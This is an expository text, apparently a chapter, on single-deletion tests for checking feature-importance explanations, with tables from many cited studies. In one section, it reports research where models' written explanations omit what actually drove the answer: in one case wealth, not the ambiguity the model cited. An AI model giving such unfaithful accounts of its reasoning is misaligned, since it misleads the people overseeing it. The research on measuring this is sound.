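Suppose that all four features in the lender's model are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that income has a correlation of one third with the repayment record and none with the other two features. The Shapley values with conditional filling are then 2.5 for the repayment record, 2 for years in the job, −1 for debts and 0.5 for income. The faulty explanation's score of 0.5 for income would be correct as a conditional score, but it would still be wrong as a sign that the model uses income. Its scores of 2 for the repayment record and 3 for years in the job would be wrong with either filling.

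## Single-deletion tests on language models

To run a single-deletion test on a language model, the tester has to decide which piece of text counts as a feature and how to remove it. The tester also has to decide how to measure a change in the output, which is usually a written answer rather than a single number.

### Removing text

| Feature | Common ways to remove it | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
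| Token or word | Delete it, put a mask token in its place, or set its internal representation to zero | The sentence may become ungrammatical, or reverse its meaning if the word was "not" |
| Sentence | Delete it | Words such as "she" in the next sentence may no longer refer to anything |
| Document | Delete it | Another document may contain the same fact |
| Concept, such as an applicant's gender | Have a second model rewrite the prompt without it | The rewriting may change other things too |

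Any of these can produce an out-of-distribution input, though rewriting usually keeps the text more natural than the others do.

To measure the output change, testers usually generate an answer once, keep it fixed, and check how probable the model finds that same answer after each deletion. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this as

Δ_i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i).

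R is the answer, Q is the question, C is the text supplied with the question, and s_i is the part removed. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the answer is the single token "Paris" and a deletion lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the output change is log 4, or about 1.39.

Keeping the answer fixed spares the tester from judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But if the model writes out its reasoning first and the tester keeps that fixed too, deleting a sentence may hardly change the probability of the final answer, because the reasoning already contains the facts from that sentence. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for closed models. Without them, the tester has to sample many answers and count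 how often each one occurs.

### The cost, and some shortcuts

Testing a prompt with 200 sentences takes 201 runs, and each run processes almost the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues combine several ways to reduce this computation.

- Caching: a language model reads from left to right, so deleting sentence 150 doesn't affect its processing of the first 149. Storing that work saves about half the computation in theory, and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.
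- Paragraphs first: the software removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effects, and then removes single sentences from those. If the 200 sentences form 20 paragraphs of equal length and the software keeps two, it needs 21 runs on the full text and 21 on a text a tenth as long. That is nearly nine times cheaper than 201 full runs.
- A smaller model: a model from the same family computes the output changes for the large model's answer. On one question-answering dataset, the changes from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.
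- Pruning: the small model picks out the most promising sentences, and only those go to the large model.

Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues judged the approximations by how well they found the few sentences whose deletion changed the output unusually much. That suits finding the source of an answer, but a single-deletion test also needs accurate figures for the sentences that matter little. The paragraph method and pruning discard most of those sentences without measuring their separate effects on the large model. Caching is safe for a test because it affects the measured output changes only through rounding.

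### Repeated evidence

Prompts often contain the same fact more than once, especially when a search engine has gathered the documents. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when two documents state the fact, 0.90 when only one does, and 0.05 when neither does. As in the OR model, one document is nearly enough, so removing either lowers the answer's log probability by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 2.94.

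Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents with charts and tables repeat the facts needed to answer a question. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a required fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. Often a sentence repeated a number from a chart. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had them. A language model did the annotation, and two people who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true rate is probably higher.

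They then masked the evidence in questions that models had answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Fact has copies, marked location masked | Fact has copies, all known copies masked | Fact has no known copies, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
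| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Between 41% and 56% of each model's correct answers survived masking of the marked location but not the full masking. For those answers, a reader who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't needed the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that always contained a copy. Some answers survived even the full masking because the value was still visible in a figure or logo, so the effect may be larger than measured.

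The remedy is to treat the fact as the feature, remove all its copies together, and compare the output change with the sum of their scores. Results from ContextCite, a method that scores parts of a prompt by removing random groups of them, support adding up the scores. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third of what it would have scored without them, but all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage did for a fact without copies. Finding the copies automatically is harder. Masking the copies found by Yuan and colleagues' detector had most of the effect of masking every known copy, but the detector found only about half the pages with copies when it searched whole documents.

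Repetition also interferes with the paragraph shortcut. If two paragraphs contain the same fact and only one is kept after the first round, deleting the sentence that states the fact can change the output a lot in the shortened text, even though deleting it from the full text would change almost nothing.

Masking every copy of a fact still can't show which copy the model used. If passages A and B both state the fact, the three results of removing A, B or both are each the same whether the model relied on A, on B, or on each of them in part. Giving the two passages different values would show which one the model's answer follows when they conflict, but not which one it used when they agreed.

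The model's own memory can also hold a copy of the deleted information. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by changing a value, usually a date, everywhere in the supplied passages instead of deleting it, then asking the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the new value and from memory if it gave the old one. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. These rates depend on how much they changed the date. For one model, the rate was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for changes of more than a century.

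They then checked whether the output change from deleting a passage could distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from memory ranks as more memory-like than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667. ContextCite, tried on one model, did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues explain that when the passages or the model's memory repeat the evidence, the answer stays likely after a deletion, whether it came from memory or the passages.

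Comparing the model's output with and without all the passages worked better, particularly at the one token that stated the value. The average AUROC was 0.79 at that token and 0.67 over the whole sentence, where about a dozen other tokens diluted the signal. A tester interested in one fact in an answer should therefore measure the output change at the tokens that state it.

### Attention weights

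Single deletion was part of an early dispute about explaining text models. Many of these models compute attention weights, which set how much each position in the text contributes to a later stage of the calculation. Researchers often presented these weights as importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by removing each word in turn and comparing the output changes with the weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

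For Jain and Wallace's main type of model, which reads the text in both directions, the average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. For film reviews it was about 0.3, so the two lists agreed on the order of roughly 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was much higher in a simpler model that processed each word separately. They suspect this is because the main model's internal state at each position also holds information about other words, so a large weight on "film" may really reflect the "terrible" before it.

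They don't treat the output changes as ground truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise. But noise alone wouldn't explain why the output changes generally agreed better with gradients than with attention.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to that experiment because it swaps in weights that the trained model would not have computed. They find the comparison with single deletions convincing.

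However, when they retrained the models with equal attention on every word, some hardly got worse. On the newsgroup posts, which gave the lowest τ (0.05), the F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The weakest correlation therefore comes from a task where the learned attention weights made little difference.

### Token scores in current models

Tests of token scores in current language models mostly remove many tokens at once. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the representations of the highest-scored tokens to zero and measures the fall in the probability of the correct next token, then repeats the test keeping only those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares scoring methods on six models with a fixed response, and one of its tests also removes tokens in order of their scores. One of the methods it compares is occlusion, which scores tokens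 by removing them one at a time.

Tests that remove groups of tokens can be unfair if the methods remove different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089, because the model saw more of the review.

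To solve this, they raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

The Grad-ELLM paper tests nine sets of scores, including random ones and those from its own method, on two models and five datasets. The table shows some of the results for removing high-scored tokens, and higher values are better. The middle column leaves out BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

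| Scores | Llama, all five datasets | Llama, without BoolQ | Mistral, all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Raw attention | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Grad-ELLM has the best average on both models, but its lead on Llama comes entirely from BoolQ. A result of 1 means the removals changed the output as much as blanking the whole prompt. On BoolQ every method, including random scoring, got a result above 1.5, so partly blanked prompts changed the output more than a fully blanked one did. The model may have been reacting to the damaged text as much as to the missing information. On Mistral, no method did much better than random scoring.

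In a companion test that keeps the high-scored tokens, all the methods beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. Huang and Chan note that in both tests, the methods generally beat random scores only when the expected share was above about half.

A single-deletion test removes every token exactly once whatever the scores are, so it doesn't need their correction. Single tokens in a long prompt, like single pixels, may have effects too small to measure. If so, sentences are a better unit.

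### Explanations that models write themselves

A language model can also explain its answer in words. To test such an explanation by deletion, a tester first has to turn it into scores. The simplest way is to score each feature 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if it doesn't.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that inserts words into the input. If the insertion changes the model's answer, the new explanation should mention at least one of the inserted words. But a model could always pass by copying the whole input into its explanation.

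Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed that loophole with the correlational counterfactual test. They insert a random adjective or adverb and measure the shift in the probabilities of the possible answers:

shift = ½ · Σ |p(answer before) − p(answer after)|, summing over the possible answers.

The result is the correlation, over many insertions, between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Copying the input no longer helps, because the explanation has to mention influential words more often than others. Each insertion is a single deletion in reverse, since removing the new word restores the original text. The test measures one feature per input and pools the measurements into one correlation.

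In one example, the text describes people in a carriage "pulled by four horses", and the model has to judge the statement that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation was that the horses are not scrawny because they are joyous. The test counts this as a success because the word was influential and the explanation mentions it.

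They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks. The table shows the correlations when the model answered first and explained afterwards.

| Model | Comparing two sentences (e-SNLI) | Multiple choice (ECQA) | Spotting nonsense (ComVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

The older test would have ranked the tasks differently. The largest model's explanations failed it least often on the multiple-choice questions, at 24.1%. But those explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words about equally often, and the correlation is close to zero.

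A follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models from 13 families and found a weakness in the correlation, which favours short explanations when influential words are very rare. Random insertions rarely change an answer, and on ComVE only 1.4% of them changed one large model's answer.

Suppose one model writes long explanations that mention 90% of the influential words and 20% of the others. Another writes short explanations that mention 30% of the influential words and 1% of the others. The table gives the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word.

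| Share of insertions that change the answer | Long explanations | Short explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1.4% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The explanations are the same in both rows, but the ranking reverses. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of five different lengths and record what share of the influential words, and what share of the other words, the explanations of each length mention. They combine these shares into an AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. Within each family, larger models scored higher. They caution that the tasks involve ordinary common sense, where there is little reason to expect an accurate model's explanation to hide how it reached an answer.

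*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whole concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms, which are closer to what people usually worry about than random adjectives. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The causal effect of a concept is how much the distribution of the tested model's answers changes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The implied effect is how often the tested model's explanations present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness for a question is the Pearson correlation between the causal effects and implied effects of its concepts.

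The study used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 sampled responses to each version of a question. Each question has only a few concepts, so the study used a statistical model that shares information between questions. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
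| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model came first on both tasks, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order. All three models are also well behind those in use in 2026.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had a causal effect of 0.64 and an implied effect of 0, while the tasks they were doing had a causal effect of 0.03 and an implied effect of 1. The model nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the men's wealth was removed, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question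 was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training against social bias had affected the answer, and that the explanations masked this influence.

Neither test checks the direction of an influence, so an explanation gets full credit for citing a patient's age as a reason against a treatment even if age counted in favour of it. Like other single-deletion tests, they can also miss the influence of repeated evidence. If a question gives someone's gender through both a name and a pronoun, changing only one may have little effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

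Neither test can show how the model arrived at its answer. Both compare changes in the input with changes in the answer and the explanation, and many internal processes could produce the same pattern. In the horse example, "joyous" affected the answer and the explanation mentions it, but the model may not have inferred from the horses' joy that they weren't scrawny. It might have associated a cheerful word with a contradiction and produced the argument afterwards.

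## How far the result of the test can be trusted

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ask two standard questions about measuring instruments like the single-deletion test. The first is whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure, and the second is whether it is reliable, meaning that its results are consistent. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers can't check validity directly because they don't have the true importance scores, so most of the evidence concerns reliability.

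### Circularity

The easiest way for a scoring method to pass the test is to use the test's own formula. Leave-one-out does this, so its correlation is 1 for any model, even one with random weights, if it uses the same replacement values and output as the test.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compared several methods on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the output changes from deleting single words. The last column shows an incremental measure, which is the average fall in the output when the top-scored words are missing minus the average fall when only those words remain. Higher is better in both columns.

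| Scores | Single deletion | Incremental measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| LIME | 0.527 | 0.649 |
| Order found by search | 0.438 | 0.720 |
| SHAP | 0.369 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.481 |
| Raw gradient | 0.162 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Leave-one-out gets a perfect score on single deletion and ranks fifth on the incremental measure. The third row comes from a search for the order of words that maximises the incremental measure. The search builds the order one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial orders at each step. It took slightly less time than LIME.

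Zhou and Shah point out that any test can be turned into an explanation method by searching for the scores that do best on it, and they ask why anyone who trusts the test would use scores that do worse. Any explanation method can also be turned into a test by measuring how far other scores are from its own. A single-deletion test is leave-one-out turned into a test in this way, so it can be no better as a standard than leave-one-out is as an explanation.

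Zhou and Shah found little sign that optimising for one test made the searched order do badly on others. With the searched order, removing 25.2% of the words was enough on average to change the model's decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 40.6% for leave-one-out. But this measure also removes words in order of their scores, so it is closely related to the one they optimised.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a neural network to rank pixels in the order that optimizes the insertion and deletion curves. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, with four image classifiers. The network's average result, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, was 0.494, compared with 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.422 for RISE, which hides random parts of the image.

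Even so, their method came only fifth on one of the four classifiers, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest this is because the trained network predicts a ranking for each new image without trying out any removals on it. On another classifier, the method's result was 0.466 when they replaced pixels with zero and 0.261 when they blurred them, though it stayed ahead of the two methods they compared it with. They had used both replacements in training, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do with an unfamiliar one. They also note that the scores give only an order and that their sizes don't reflect how far the output falls. The method could therefore do well on the curves but fail a test of proportionality.

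In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) criticise a different method, DiffIG, because its developers trained part of it on nearly the same measure they used to evaluate it. On a separate measure, faithfulness correlation, DiffIG scored −0.0025, and two other methods in the same comparison scored −0.0042 and −0.0093. This measure may have been unable to separate good feature-importance scores from bad ones, so DiffIG's low result may not be a sign of overfitting.

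Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that researchers should stop trying to improve results on unreliable tests and work on the tests instead. The defence of optimising for single-deletion tests is that predicting the effect of a removal is useful in itself. Someone who wants to know how the model's output would change without a feature can get exactly that from leave-one-out. This defence supports the claim that the scores predict single removals, but not the broader claim that the explanation is faithful.

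A close match means more when the scores are calculated differently from the deletion test. Gradient times input, for example, needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. If it predicts the effects of 196 separate removals, it saves a lot of computation, and the match isn't guaranteed by how the scores are calculated.

Circularity also varies in degree. Leave-one-out scores computed with one replacement value may agree only loosely with a test that uses another, as happened with the lender's model. If integrated gradients and the test both use black, they share only the replacement value, but Covert and colleagues' digit experiment showed that removing features the same way as the test can give an explanation a large advantage. The tester should therefore say which choices the explanation and the test share.

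If the replacement values are random, the tester can also run the single deletions twice with different seeds and correlate the two sets of output changes. If the two sets correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between the importance scores and the output changes is about as high as could be expected.

### Chance and controls

Four features have 24 possible orders, so random scores will put them in exactly the right order one time in 24. For ten features the chance is one in 3.6 million, but partial agreement is still common. With random scores and no ties, the Spearman correlation for n features averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). The table shows the lowest correlation that is significant at the 5% level for a single input.

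| Number of features | Standard deviation by chance | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 196 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

These limits are two-sided, so scores in reverse order also count as a departure from chance. If only positive agreement counts, the limit for ten features is about 0.56, and a perfect match on four features is just significant.

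Testing many inputs solves the problem of small numbers of features. If the scores were in random order, the average correlation over m inputs with n features each would have a standard deviation of 1/√(m(n − 1)), which is 0.058 for 100 applicants with four features each. An average correlation of 0.12 would then be statistically significant, meaning only that the scores are better than a random order, and would still be a poor match.

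Running random scores through the same software can reveal a fault in the measure. One measure that Zhou and Shah tried adds words from least to most important and checks that the output rises steadily, much like the monotonicity measure in AIX360. Random scores got 0.599 and the best real method got 0.521. Zhou and Shah concluded that the measure was fundamentally flawed.

Random scores are easy to beat, so the tester also needs harder controls. For images, Tomsett and colleagues used an edge detector, which produces plausible heat maps without using the model. Another control gives each input the explanation of a different input. Suppose that every applicant gets the scores 3, 2, −1 and 0. For an applicant whose values are 0.8, 1.1, 0.5 and 1, the output changes are 2.4, 2.2, −0.5 and 0, and their correlation with the scores is 0.98. An explanation that doesn't score higher than this fixed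 list adds no information about the individual applicant.

Using a map from another image as the control also helps when heat maps are smooth. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores and similar output changes, so a smooth map unrelated to the model will reach a high correlation by chance more often than the table suggests. The borrowed map keeps this smoothness, whereas shuffling the patches would destroy it and make the control too easy to beat.

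For a confidence interval, the tester can use the bootstrap:

1. From the inputs tested, draw the same number at random, allowing repeats.
2. Average their correlations.
3. Do this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The tester should draw whole inputs, not single features, because the features of one input aren't independent of each other.

To compare two explanations, the tester should look at the difference between their correlations on each input. Suppose the correlations average 0.50 for one explanation and 0.45 for the other over 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. If the tester treats them as separate samples, the difference of 0.05 between the averages has a standard error of 0.042, which is inconclusive. But if the differences on each input have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard error of the average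 difference is 0.01, and the first explanation is clearly better. Kavak and Wachinger compared methods in pairs this way and corrected for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 48 comparisons at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average.

An interval of this kind covers only the variation between inputs. It doesn't show how the result would change with another replacement value or another model. It also leaves out the noise from random replacements unless the tester repeats the removals. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that infidelity varied so much with the random changes that they used 640 runs of the model to compute it, compared with 40 for their own measure, which involves no randomness. A single-deletion test with fixed replacement values doesn't have this noise either.

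### Reliability

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychology, where researchers ask whether different raters agree about the same people. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the images agree:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

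The experiment tested four explanation methods on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a classifier that got 86% of the images right. The single-deletion test removed 100 randomly chosen pixels, one at a time, and computed the Pearson correlation for each image. The table shows alpha with two replacements. The incremental test removed up to 100 pixels, starting with the highest-scored.

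| Test | Methods ranked | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | Four | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Single deletion | Four plus edge detection | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Incremental deletion | Four | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Incremental deletion | Four plus edge detection | 0.48 | 0.22 |

None of these values is close to 0.65, and single deletion did worst. Its results also correlated only weakly with those of incremental deletion on the same images, at 0.34 for raw gradients, 0.11 for gradient times input and 0.00 for SHAP.

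Several features of this experiment made it hard for single deletion to do well. One pixel is about 0.1% of the image, and removing it probably changed the output very little. The output was a probability that started above 0.99 for 59% of the images. Tomsett and colleagues compared the scores with signed output changes, although two of the four methods give only positive scores. The average correlation was close to zero for every method, so the rankings may have been mostly noise. Tomsett and colleagues warn that their results apply to one model and one task, and show only that such tests can be unreliable.

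A low alpha can come from noise in the test, but it can also arise because one method really is better for some images and another for others. In either case, the method with the best average may not be the best for the next image. How the model is trained also matters, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes training changes to make the rankings more consistent.

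In an example from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared three methods on a network that recognises digits pasted onto photographs. Two faithfulness measures disagreed completely, with the raw gradient ranked first by one and last by the other.

Two proposed checks on the test don't need the true scores. In the first, the tester makes small changes to the input or to the model's weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged, and the result of the test should hardly change. In the second, the tester makes disruptive changes, such as randomising the weights, and the result should change clearly.

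The small changes are a sensible check for single deletion. The disruptive changes are harder to interpret, because leave-one-out scores computed for the randomised model would still get a perfect correlation. That result would be correct, since the scores accurately describe what single removals do to that model. If the tester instead compares the original model's scores with the randomised model's output changes, the correlation should fall.

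Kavak and Wachinger's much larger comparison covers 15 explanation methods, three image collections and two classifiers. It uses nine measures, five of which assess faithfulness. The measure closest to single deletion is the faithfulness estimate, which they computed on 48 groups of values sorted by score. The table shows how some of the methods rank, by average result, among the 13 versions they tested in all six settings.

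| Method | Deletion curve | Insertion curve | Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients averaged over 16 noise images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over 16 random paths | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 10 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
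| Integrated gradients from black | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Absolute gradient | 13 | 6 | 11= | 12 | 6= |

Across all 13 methods, the rankings from the deletion curve have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with those from the faithfulness estimate, but only 0.08 with those from the monotonicity correlation. Some of the 13 are versions of the same method, which probably makes the measures look more consistent than they are. The results can also be low in absolute terms. The winning method's faithfulness correlation was 0.21, and no other method reached 0.08.

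These are averages over thousands of images, so they don't contradict Tomsett and colleagues' finding that two tests can disagree about individual images.

The software also seems to have wrongly dropped the signs of the scores before computing the faithfulness estimate and the monotonicity correlation. Absolute and signed gradients have exactly the same averages on both measures, although their signs differ.

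### When measures disagree

More data can remove disagreement caused by noise, but some measures would disagree even with perfect data. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, described earlier, infidelity and the two measures based on the top-scored features each rank a different explanation first. The model isn't especially strange, since restoring a missing feature never lowers its output.

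Eight published measures can be written in the same form, which specifies the altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. A single-deletion test compares the original with n inputs that each lack one feature, pairs each output change with that feature's importance score, and usually combines the pairs in a correlation.

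Measures could disagree because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, because the measures test different claims under the same idea, or because they measure the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason best explains the differences between these eight measures, since all eight score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs. They therefore want testers to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

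Their main case is the US credit-refusal notice mentioned earlier. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons. They group related features into factors, compute Shapley values for the log-odds of default relative to an approved applicant, and name the factors with the largest values.

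The approved applicant plays the same role as the replacement values in a single-deletion test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explaining the refusal should show the refused applicant where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows this, but its example uses someone well above the threshold.

The purpose of the notice is less helpful for deciding how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

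| Factor | Output change | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender used Shapley values to choose the reasons, a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If the lender chose the reasons by output change instead, the notice would include credit use.

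Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should use output changes to choose the reasons they give. If either of two factors were enough for a penalty, as in the OR model, deleting either one alone would leave the output unchanged. The rules don't determine how lenders should choose the reasons either, because they don't require a lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

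A lender relying on the output changes in the table would also be misled. It would recommend correcting credit history and credit use, which lowers the log-odds by only 4, while correcting missed payments and inquiries lowers them by 5.5. Correcting missed payments together with either credit use or credit history lowers them the most, by 7. Neither method identifies such a pair, so a lender that wants to tell applicants which two corrections would help most should test pairs.

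### Models whose workings are known

Researchers can also check the test on a model they already understand. For a formula like the lender's, the correct scores should pass, and scores with deliberate errors should do worse. Planting null features applies this check to scores that should be zero.

Iselborn and colleagues tried incremental deletion on linear models of credit records and of photographs of skin lesions. The gradient of a linear model is exactly its weights, so it correctly describes the effect of small changes. Yet it did barely better than random scores, because the measure ignores the direction in which a replacement moves the feature. If a feature has a positive weight and the replacement raises its value, the output goes up, which counts as evidence against the positive score under this measure. Their own measure reverses the sign in such cases. The check on a known model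 therefore showed that the test and the scores measured different things, as in the earlier comparison of raw gradients with single deletions.

Zhou and Shah instead gave each film-review sentence a random label and planted words in it that revealed the label. A model trained on this data can do well only by using the planted words. In one version, they inserted a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", at the beginning or end. In another, they replaced common words throughout, for example using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The table shows precision, which for a sentence with k planted words is the share of its k highest-scored words that were planted.

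| Scores | One inserted word | Replacements throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Raw gradient | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Leave-one-out would score perfectly on a matching single-deletion test in both columns, but it found planted words reliably only when there was only one planted word. With replacements throughout, several words carry the same information, so removing one may change little.

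This check isn't circular, because the tester uses information that the explanation method doesn't have, namely which words are planted. Zhou and Shah compare it to marking a model's predictions against labels withheld from the model. In an ordinary single-deletion test, the explanation method can compute everything that the tester computes.

The check can mislead because the tester knows which words reveal the label but not which of them the model uses. If the model relies on only some, low scores for the others are correct. Researchers can also plant only fairly simple evidence, and success on it may not carry over to other models. The difference between the two columns shows this even within one kind of model and one kind of text. Tomsett and colleagues tried to use rules from tests of human visual reasoning to produce images with known correct heat maps. They had to use very simple models,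 and the results didn't predict their findings with more complex ones.

### What a report of the test must state

Sarpong and Commey argue that importance scores are meaningful only together with the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use the scores. A report of a single-deletion test should state at least the following.

- The unit removed, the number of units per input, and how the tester combined scores within a unit.
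- The model and the output followed, such as the log-odds of a fixed class.
- The replacement values in the test and in the explanation, and the results for each replacement tried.
- The statistic, whether the scores kept their signs, and whether the tester averaged over inputs or pooled them.
- The number of inputs, how the tester chose them, the spread of results between them, and a confidence interval.
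- The results for random scores, for leave-one-out, and for a control that ignores the model or the individual input.
- The scores of planted null features, separately from the correlation.
- Whether anyone trained or tuned the explanation method on this test or a similar one.
- What the explanation is for, and why the effect of removing one feature at a time matters for that use.
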